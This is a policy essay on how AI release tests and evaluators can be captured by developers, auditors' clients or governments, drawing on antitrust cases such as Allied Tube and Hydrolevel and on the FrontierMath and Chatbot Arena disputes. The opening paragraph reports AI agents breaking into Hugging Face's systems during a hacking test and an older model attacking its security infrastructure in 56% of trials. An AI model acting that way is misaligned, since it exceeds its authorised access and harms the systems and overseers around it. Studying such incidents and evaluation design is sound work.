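In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The company paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its rules while Astra was still in development. It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

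Adding that test so late was sensible, because the danger was new and had already caused harm. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own model and announced the perfect result two days before launch. An outside evaluator with the same idea would have needed OpenAI's permission to try it.

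## How owners and committees have used tests against rivals

AI release gates are too new to have produced many court cases, but other industries have used similar gates for decades. In four well-documented disputes, a competitor complained that whoever controlled a test or technical code had used it to keep a product off the market. Two of the complaints succeeded in court, one failed, and one never reached court. All four concern capture, the use of a testing or rule-making role to serve a private interest instead of its stated purpose.

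### Apache and the Java test kit

Sun Microsystems, the company that created the Java programming platform, set up the Java Community Process in 1998 to write Java's specifications. Whoever led the work on a specification had to supply a test kit so that other developers could show that their own versions of the software conformed. For Java SE, the main edition, Sun led the work and owned the kit.

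Developers whose version passed the tests could call it compatible with Java, and they and their users received a licence to any patents needed to implement the specification. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that produces open-source software, started Harmony, its own version of Java SE, in May 2005. It could publish Harmony without passing, but then it could not claim compatibility, and its users might face patent claims.

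Apache asked for the test kit in August 2006. Sun offered it free, but only under a licence that limited where people could use the tested software. The Apache Software Foundation gave the example of a Dell desktop computer, whose owner could run Harmony freely unless the computer sat in an enclosed cabinet, such as a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine. Open-source licences don't allow such limits, so Apache could not have released a tested Harmony as open source on Sun's terms.

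Apache made the dispute public on April 10, 2007. In *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, Magnusson (2007) accused Sun of harming open software to protect its commercial Java business, and gave it 30 days to offer an acceptable licence or explain why it couldn't. He argued that Sun was breaking the Java Community Process's membership agreement, which barred the leader of a specification from restricting anyone's right to create or distribute an independent version. Apache already had more than 15 other Java test kits under licences with no such limits.

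Sun did not give way, and Oracle bought the company before the two sides had settled. Apache resigned from the Java Community Process in December 2010, still without the licence it wanted. *Apache Leaves Java Community Process* (Babcock, 2010) quotes Lew Tucker, a former Sun executive, who said Sun had been close to resolving the issue before the sale. Paul Fremantle, who had once helped lead a Java working group, thought Oracle feared losing the fees it charged for Java on mobile phones, since Harmony would have given phone makers an alternative. Oracle could have answered that it was only continuing Sun's policy. Doug Lea, who represented independent developers on the Java Community Process's executive committee, had already declined to stand again because he no longer considered the organisation "a credible specification and standards body".

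Harmony never took Sun's tests because Apache never accepted the terms for taking them. The owner of a compulsory AI safety test could also set terms that a rival would refuse, for instance by testing the rival's model only if the rival agreed not to sell to hospitals. Apache's reading of the membership agreement seems better than Sun's, but Apache never sued, so no court ruled on it. The agreement did Apache little good because nobody inside the Java Community Process could make Sun or Oracle comply.

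### Google's control over Android phones

Any manufacturer can use the Android operating system for free, but Google controls the Android name and its own apps, such as Gmail and Maps. In 2010, a manufacturer could use those only if its phone met a written standard, the Compatibility Definition Document, and passed an automated set of tests, the Compatibility Test Suite. Google wrote both and also had to approve each phone in writing before it went on sale. The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Skyhook Wireless, Inc. vs. Google Inc* (2014) notes that compatibility was vital to selling a phone because it also gave users access to over 400,000 apps from other developers.

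Google's licence let it change the standard and the tests at any time before it certified a phone. Gruber (2011) quotes the journalist Nilay Patel, who concluded from court documents that nothing stopped Google from changing them to keep a particular phone off the market. This slightly overstates Google's power, because Motorola's contract said Google must not unreasonably withhold or delay its approval. But a manufacturer with phones ready to ship would have struggled to enforce that clause in time.

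Skyhook Wireless sold XPS, software that works out where a phone is. Motorola agreed in September 2009 to install it on Android phones, and Samsung signed a deal in May 2010. Google learned about Motorola's deal on April 26, 2010, when Skyhook announced that Motorola was replacing Google's location service. Google relied on data from phones to keep its location database accurate, so its staff immediately began discussing the risk that other manufacturers would switch. On May 28, Google told Motorola not to ship phones with XPS.

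The phones had passed Google's automated tests, so Google relied on its reading of the written standard. Android had one channel for GPS positions and another for positions estimated from cell towers and Wi-Fi. XPS blended all these sources and reported the result through the GPS channel. An app that requested a GPS position could therefore receive a rougher estimate labeled as GPS. Google said this would mislead apps and contaminate its own database.

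Skyhook sued in September 2010. Its co-founder alleged that Google had rewritten its compatibility standards the week after the Motorola announcement, specifically to exclude XPS (Xconomy, *Skyhook, Fighting for Its Life in Suit Against Google, Cries Foul*). Google called the suit "a baseless complaint", according to Engadget. A judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2011 (Letzing, 2011, *Court lets Skyhook case against Google proceed*), and the court unsealed more than 750 pages of documents.

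In a 2010 email about phone manufacturers, Dan Morrill, who managed Android's compatibility programme, wrote that Google was "using compatibility as a club to make them do things we want". He thought this was obvious to the manufacturers. BetaNews' *Internal emails show Google's tight control over Android* (2011) quotes the email.

But the same judge later ruled for Google without a trial, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld that decision in November 2014, even though it read disputed facts in Skyhook's favour. The appeals court found that Google had a contractual right to stop the phones and that the technical fault was real. Engineers at Motorola and Skyhook had worried about the fault before Google knew of the deal, and in February 2010 a Motorola employee had warned that it might stop the phones from shipping. Google had also told Motorola it could use XPS if Skyhook corrected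 the fault, and Skyhook submitted a revised version on June 4.

The Motorola deal then collapsed over a different issue. Skyhook insisted that Motorola disable the data collection in Google's apps, and Google insisted that Motorola leave the apps intact. Samsung gave the cost of XPS as one reason for dropping it. The court accepted that Google had partly been protecting its own business but did not consider competition an improper motive.

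Little except Skyhook's word therefore supports its claim of a last-minute rewrite, and the appeals court's opinion mentions neither a rewrite nor Morrill's email. The case is better evidence of how much power Google had than of Google abusing it. The court considered only whether Google had stayed within its contracts, because Skyhook did not argue that the contracts were unlawful.

The European Commission did make that argument about Google's Android contracts. Among other things, it objected that manufacturers who wanted Google's app store and search app had to accept "anti-fragmentation" obligations, which discouraged them from distributing incompatible versions of Android. It fined Google in 2018, and the EU's highest court upheld a fine of €4.125 billion on July 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). Google had argued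 that it was protecting compatibility, but its internal documents showed that it had knowingly designed the obligations to limit access to incompatible versions, according to PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal*.

The American and European rulings are compatible, because the owner of a gate can write rules that exclude competitors and still apply them correctly to every product.

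### 230 new members for one vote

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through a building's walls and floors. Almost all conduit was steel in 1980, when a company called Indian Head began to offer a plastic version. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), plastic conduit had to meet the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, published the code and revised it every three years. Many state and local governments adopted it as law with little or no change. Testing laboratories normally refused to list products that didn't meet it, and many insurers and inspectors rejected them too. The association therefore had a de facto veto over new kinds of conduit.

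One of its expert panels approved plastic conduit for the 1981 code. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no.

Together they recruited 230 people and paid over $100,000 for their memberships, registration and attendance. Allied alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director. Group leaders with walkie-talkies and hand signals told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of them spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion.

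The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164, and the steel companies would have lost with five fewer recruits. The companies paid at least $435 a vote. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that Allied and its allies had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had a scientific basis, because the material might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

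Allied argued that it had merely been lobbying. Under a doctrine from a 1961 case about railway companies, businesses do not break antitrust law by jointly pressing the government for laws that hurt their competitors. Allied said that because so many governments copied the code, influencing the association was a way of influencing them. The trial judge agreed and overturned the verdict, but the appeals court reinstated it, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

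The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that no government had given the association any official authority, and that many of the people voting had money at stake. Allied could lobby governments directly or put accurate scientific evidence before the association, but it could not fill the deciding body with people who shared its financial interest. Obeying the association's rules did not protect Allied, because an association can't make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting weak rules. Allied's lawyer conceded that the immunity would not have covered a rule giving steel companies a veto over changes to the code.

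The ruling was about immunity only, and the majority admitted that it was a close case. Justice White dissented and would have granted immunity. He argued that writing these codes was part of making law, because states adopted them almost automatically. He also objected, rightly, that the majority's appeal to the "context and nature" of Allied's conduct was too vague to guide lower courts. But his approach would have left the steel companies free to pack the next meeting too.

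The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, so packing one meeting had delayed a competitor by three to six years.

### A chairman answers his own question

The steel companies needed hundreds of people, but in 1971 a boiler-parts company achieved a similar result with one letter. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how it did so.

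The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. One sentence in the code required each heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay. Early in 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

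John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they decided to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay complied with the code. James and Hardin helped draft the question so that the answer would probably be no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

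ASME's staff routinely passed such questions to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin received the question he had helped to write. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME's stationery.

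The answer was wrong. The code set the water level at which the fuel had to stop, and a delayed device could meet that requirement if the installer placed it high enough. Suppose the water falls by one centimetre every ten seconds and the device waits 20 seconds before it cuts off the fuel. If its sensor is three centimetres above the lowest visible part of the gauge, the fuel stops while the water is still one centimetre above that point.

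McDonnell & Miller's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In its June 1972 reply, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a closing warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary of Hydrolevel's device after the reply.

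After the Wall Street Journal reported on Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. James's part in drafting the question became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable, ruling that an organisation must answer for antitrust violations by people who appear to act with its authority, even if it did not know about, approve or benefit from those violations. The Court reasoned mainly that if an organisation were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would do best to know as little as possible about its officials. Only ASME could take systematic precautions, and it had let Hardin interpret the code "without any meaningful safeguards".

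Justice Powell, writing for three dissenters, objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the nonprofit to potentially crippling damages. The objection was serious because most of the people who do this work are volunteers. But a rule that nobody may answer a question they helped to write would have stopped Hardin with almost no extra work. The majority also noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported on safety grounds.

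### A remedy for each route

| Route to capture | Remedy | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the test | The owner must license it to everyone on the same terms | The owner can still write a test that suits its own product |
| Changing the test | Each product faces a fixed version, and people without a competing product approve changes | Disputes over how to read the fixed version |
| Packing the vote | Balanced groups of voters, with a cut-off date for new members | Members can disguise whom they work for |
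| Interpreting the test | Someone with no stake answers, and the question and answer are public | Honest answers that are too cautious |

Apache believed its existing agreement entitled it to the Java test kit, but an open licence needs someone to enforce it. An AI release gate could instead require the owner of any blocking test to deposit it with an independent laboratory. The laboratory would run the test on every developer's model for the same fee, so developers would not need a licence from the owner.

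Freezing the test would not have saved Skyhook, whose difficulty was with a fixed text and Google's right to interpret it.

Balanced membership works best if each group votes separately. The National Fire Protection Association drew its members from industry, labour, academia, insurers, medicine, firefighters and government. If each of those seven groups had cast one vote, 230 recruits from the steel industry could have swung only one of the seven votes. But industry could still have influenced the other groups, because a sales director's wife could have joined one of them and an academic may depend on a company for funding. Requiring a year's membership before voting would have been harder to evade, since Allied's recruits joined to stop one proposal.

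Interpretations are harder to oversee because there are so many. ASME was answering 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about boilers, or about 80 to 120 each working day, far too many for a full committee to handle. But it could have required a second, disinterested reviewer whenever an answer would condemn a type of product already on sale. Publishing the answers would also have helped, because Hydrolevel could have challenged Hardin's reasoning within weeks.

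Legal liability can back up all these remedies, but it is slow. The Supreme Court ruled on Hydrolevel's case 11 years after Hardin's letter, when the company was already out of business. Claude Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks of its suspension. The threat of damages may deter capture, but developers replace AI models every few months, so a lawsuit won't return a blocked model to the market while anyone still wants it.

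American antitrust law also largely exempts people who persuade the government to act. Amazon took its finding about Fable 5 to the White House rather than a private standards body. The lobbying doctrine that did not protect Allied would therefore probably have protected Amazon, even if Amazon had been trying to hurt a competitor, which the evidence does not prove. A government-run release process therefore needs its own protection against self-serving evidence, such as independent repeat tests.

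### Where the comparison with AI fails

Compatibility standards and product codes are much easier to write than a standard for model safety. ASME's rule was one sentence about the water level at which a boiler's fuel must be cut off, and judges with no training in boilers could see that Hardin's conclusion didn't follow from it. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that has reached its High threshold. If an evaluator with an interest in the outcome decided that the safeguards didn't do this, a court would have no comparably precise measure to check the decision against. Excluding people with a conflict of interest from the decision therefore matters even more for AI than it did for boilers, because abuse will be harder to prove afterwards.

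Developers can also see a compatibility test without spoiling it. If Apache had used Sun's kit to find and fix every mismatch in Harmony, Harmony would have become more compatible, which was the kit's purpose. A safety test loses its value once a developer has trained a model on the questions. Whoever runs an AI release gate can therefore give every developer the right to take a held-out test, but can't share the questions the way Sun could have shared its kit under an open licence.

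Antitrust liability rules were also designed for a different balance of harms. They protect competition, so they give a blocked company a reason to sue. People harmed by a model that should have failed would find it much harder to show that a lenient test was responsible. An evaluator that faces triple damages for a false block and nothing for a missed hazard will be tempted to pass doubtful models. Exempting good-faith safety decisions from liability would reduce that temptation, but dishonest evaluators could also use the exemption to protect themselves.

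All four disputes became public because the maker of an excluded product complained, so they are a poor guide to how often companies use their influence over a test to get their own products approved. If the steel and plastic companies had agreed to keep a test for toxic fumes out of the electrical code, neither would have sued.

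## Where money, access and politics bend AI testing

AI developers can often influence a test more easily than the steel companies, which needed 230 recruits, or the boiler-parts company, which needed a friendly chairman. This is because the people who write AI tests may need a developer's money, and the people who run them need access to its models. Government evaluators depend less on developers, but they answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to want a model released or stopped. This influence is hard to spot because nobody has to ask for a particular result.

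### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI produces FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. Few people knew at the time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see all the problems and solutions except a holdout set. Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the results. But according to The Decoder, it did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until the fifth update of its paper, in a footnote, and more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems reportedly did not know about the funding. Epoch conceded, in a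 reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that it should have insisted on being open with them, even though its contract limited what it could say. OpenAI had only verbally promised not to train models on the problems.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the holdout set was weaker than it sounded, because OpenAI would own and see the text of the 50 extra problems too, and Epoch would withhold only the solutions. OpenAI could therefore have paid mathematicians to solve them, though that would have taken a lot of work.

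None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by picking whichever version of its model does best. The 50-problem holdout could reveal wholesale memorisation, but it is too small to detect a modest advantage, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

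Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch released an update to address errors in 42% of the problems. If model releases depended on a test like this, a developer with exclusive access to the answer key could find such errors before its rivals and report only the ones that lowered its own score.

### Auditors who need the client

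Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies will hire external auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. The companies' deadline for setting internal control standards is in January, so they will choose the auditors before they settle what the auditors should check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the main risks out of its report. Patrick Sullivan similarly calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that they would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

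Both writers work for companies that sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assurance, and Patrick Sullivan is a vice president at the compliance firm A-LIGN, according to its profile of him. Their financial interest matters more for the remedy they propose than for their complaint, which anyone can check against the text of the Accord. Strict entry rules would strongly favor established audit firms over a new nonprofit started by a dozen AI researchers.

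The prospect of future fees can lead even an honest auditor to favour a client. Suppose a developer is worth $2 million in future fees to an audit firm, and a damaging report has a 30% chance of losing that business. The report would cost the firm $600,000 on average. If a wrongly favourable report has only a 5% chance of coming to light, exposure would have to cost the firm $12 million in fines and lost reputation to match that expected loss. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

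### Twenty-seven private models

Developers also decide which models outsiders can test. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ranking strongly influences how customers and journalists see a model, though no release depends on it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also scraped about 5,800 contests in early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under false names. They traced 27 of these models to Meta, which was testing them shortly before it launched Llama 4, and ten to Google, but none to an academic laboratory. A developer could see the private scores and publish only the best model.

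Picking the top score from several models inflates the result even if the models are identical. If 27 identical models each had a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the top score would overstate their quality by about 20 points. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting one model twice without telling the site's operators. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

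LMArena disputed much of the paper. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical models overlap. They do, but that is also why choosing the higher score is misleading. LMArena has a stronger objection to the paper's simulations, whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed that models vary. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It attributes any larger gain to a developer finding a better model, which it considers a good thing.

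That defence is reasonable for a popularity ranking but much weaker for a safety test, because a developer that submits 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest recorded faults has partly selected for faults the testers can't see.

The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could test privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But LMArena promised that its next policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old wording was unclear. Many of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

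Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all LMArena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained models on different amounts of this data, raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on the data helps on a similar test, but not how much it would raise a model's position in the real ranking.

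Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish every score permanently, including those of private models. Arena, as the site is now called, has not done so. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version early. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and it now lists the models it retires.

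Meta's choice of model caused a separate dispute. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 it put on the leaderboard to appeal to voters, and should have made that clearer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit". A release gate would need to include a check that the released model is the one that was tested, repeated after every update.

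### Who controls the equipment

Access also involves computers, funding and time. Adan and colleagues, who distinguish designing a test from controlling the means to run it, examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Control over design alone gave none of the African projects more than partial independence. The institutes that led the joint exercises also ran the models. Dependence on others extended beyond poorer countries, since the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

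The result is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluator can run, repeat and sustain it, so anyone without secure equipment was bound to fall short. They also had only 12 projects, from more than 200 candidate sources. The study is more useful on the question of who can take a resource away. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding lasts, but free credits from an AI company as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. An evaluator that relies on such credits has a reason to be lenient even if nobody threatens it.

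### CAISSI and the White House

A government office with its own budget should be able to avoid these pressures, but it faces others. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in fall 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

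Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a similar story from the news site The Information. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. The invitation would have come in April, about two months before the directive against Claude Fable 5, so White House influence over the centre may be older than the new reporting line.

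Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move thought it could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement instead mentioned the president's new AI task force, a risk report he had commissioned, and continued American leadership. A White House official was more direct, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

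That is a legitimate reason, and neither article identifies a finding that anyone altered. But the centre is badly placed to resist an attempt to alter one. It stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The administration also hired and dismissed one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily. Because the centre has no permanent director and publishes no reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if officials softened a result.

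### Europe's standards committee

In Europe, the concern is that industry has too much influence over AI standards. The EU's AI Act states many requirements in general terms and leaves the technical details to standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee's 143 members in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. It argued that technology firms were helping to write the rules for their own products.

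CEN and CENELEC describe their standards as the result of consensus among national delegations, and national standards bodies formally vote on them. A company therefore can't win a vote by packing the meeting with recruits, as Allied Tube did. It can still shape the drafts, because writing them takes years of meetings and large companies can most easily spare the staff. The membership figures show that industry has the opportunity to weaken a standard, but they don't show that it has. A committee with few industry experts, however, might write standards that nobody could apply.

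### How much power do benchmark makers have?

Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that benchmarks help determine what counts as "reasoning" or "safety". Laboratories that top the rankings gain prestige, citations and trust. As competing gets more expensive, those rewards go increasingly to rich companies, while smaller laboratories and groups that the tests ignore lose out. Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's term for harm that arises from many people's ordinary and individually defensible choices.

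Branford and Kraft's best evidence is about the quality of benchmarks. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of what they measured or didn't define it at all. Slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. This shows that benchmark makers have a lot of freedom to decide what a score means, but not that they use that freedom to keep competitors out. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. They go too far in writing that the FrontierMath deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", since Epoch could still test every company's models and publish the scores.

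Esposito and Zhang, whose formula for worn-out questions came up earlier, make an economic argument. Everyone who relies on a good benchmark benefits from it, but its producer receives only a fraction α of that value. Society would want the producer to keep investing until the last dollar spent brings a dollar of total benefit. The producer stops earlier, when:

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

I is the investment, C is its cost, B is the benchmark's validity and V is the social value of that validity. For example, if the value grows with the square root of spending and the producer captures half of it, the producer will spend a quarter of the ideal amount.

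The conclusion follows from the assumption that α is below 1, which is plausible, but the model doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Esposito and Zhang also use data on more than a thousand professionals from the company micro1 to show that expert evaluators are paid more, which supports their claim that good questions are expensive. They also claim that control over benchmarks brings power over how the public understands AI progress, but they support this mostly with argument.

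If nobody else will pay for a test, the likeliest sponsor is a company whose models it will evaluate. A leading developer can afford to pay for a hard test because it also gets early access and a striking result to advertise. FrontierMath fits this pattern, since Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI.

### Protecting the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1 for judging whether an assessment was independent. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need enough time and computing power. They also need at least open-ended use of the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They must control the scope, the methods and how they present the results. A release gate could refuse any outside report that didn't meet these conditions, which would rule out some rushed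 tests. But AEF-1 applies to one assessment at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition, publish a harsh report and never receive another model. To prevent that, the gate's rules would also have to guarantee the evaluator access to the developer's next few models.

Accreditation would keep out unqualified auditors. Desai recommends it where appropriate, along with independent reviews of auditors' work. AI researcher Deborah Raji has proposed a national board to certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. But it may be too early for strict requirements. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, and Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, notes that the profession the law describes doesn't exist yet. If the first accreditation rules copied those for financial or security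 audits, they could exclude the people who know most about testing AI models. Accredited firms would still depend on their clients for future contracts.

Pooled funding would deal with that dependence directly by having developers pay into a common fund, which would then hire the evaluators. Bringing CAISSI's budget up to roughly the British level would take about $70 million a year, or under $12 million from each of the six companies in the Accord, a small sum for companies of their size. Payments would have to be compulsory or fixed for several years, because otherwise a developer could threaten to leave the fund after a bad report. Whoever ran the fund would also become an obvious target for lobbying.

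Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment together with pooled funding in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories studied, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

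This evidence is stronger than that for any of the other protections, although the experiment changed several things at once and can't show which mattered most. AI would be a harder case, because a judgment about safeguards is harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions. For some hazards, such as biological weapons, only a handful of organisations may be qualified to run the tests, so a developer would soon know all of them and could try to win their favour in advance. Random assignment should still work reasonably well for common tests, such as those for jailbreaks.

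Publishing conflicts of interest is the cheapest and easiest protection to introduce, though it doesn't change anyone's incentives. If Epoch had named its funder at the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to work on OpenAI's test. Before work begins, evaluators should therefore disclose who pays them, who owns the questions and who can see the answers.

Most of these measures would do little for CAISI, because the pressure on it comes from inside the government. A legal duty to publish its findings by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed, would help more. The White House could still overrule a finding, but it would have to do so in public.

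## What testing agreements let outside evaluators do

Even a well-protected evaluator has little influence if the developer can ignore its findings. By the end of 2026, leading developers had let two governments and several private organisations test their models, and six companies had promised to hire external auditors. None of these arrangements gives an outsider formal power to stop a release.

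| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the results | Who can formally stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | CAISI | Nobody, since no result decides a release | The government and the developer | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | US security agencies, in secret | The director of the National Security Agency | The agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | The developer |
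| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The developer | The institute and the developer, with some public reports | The developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR checking its evidence | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the public after any redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and the assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI | OpenAI, then the public after any redactions | OpenAI |
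| White House Accord | The company, with an auditor checking its controls | The company | The company's board committee | The company |

The developer always keeps formal authority over a model's release, so an evaluator's influence depends on what it can see and publish, and on what the developer risks by ignoring it.

### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

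Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards. Testers can't measure how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses every question about them, so they need a version that will answer. They also need the version that the public will use, to test its safeguards.

Any of the five companies can withdraw from its agreement at any time. CAISI can't demand documents or ask a court to delay a release, and a developer that expects a bad result can decline to submit its model. The Next Web suggests that companies cooperate partly to avoid stricter rules, because several draft bills would make testing compulsory and let CAISI impose conditions on release. That motive weakens when the administration promises not to regulate.

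### A classified threshold for hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, testing works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the War Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack.
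2. The NSA director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether its model meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

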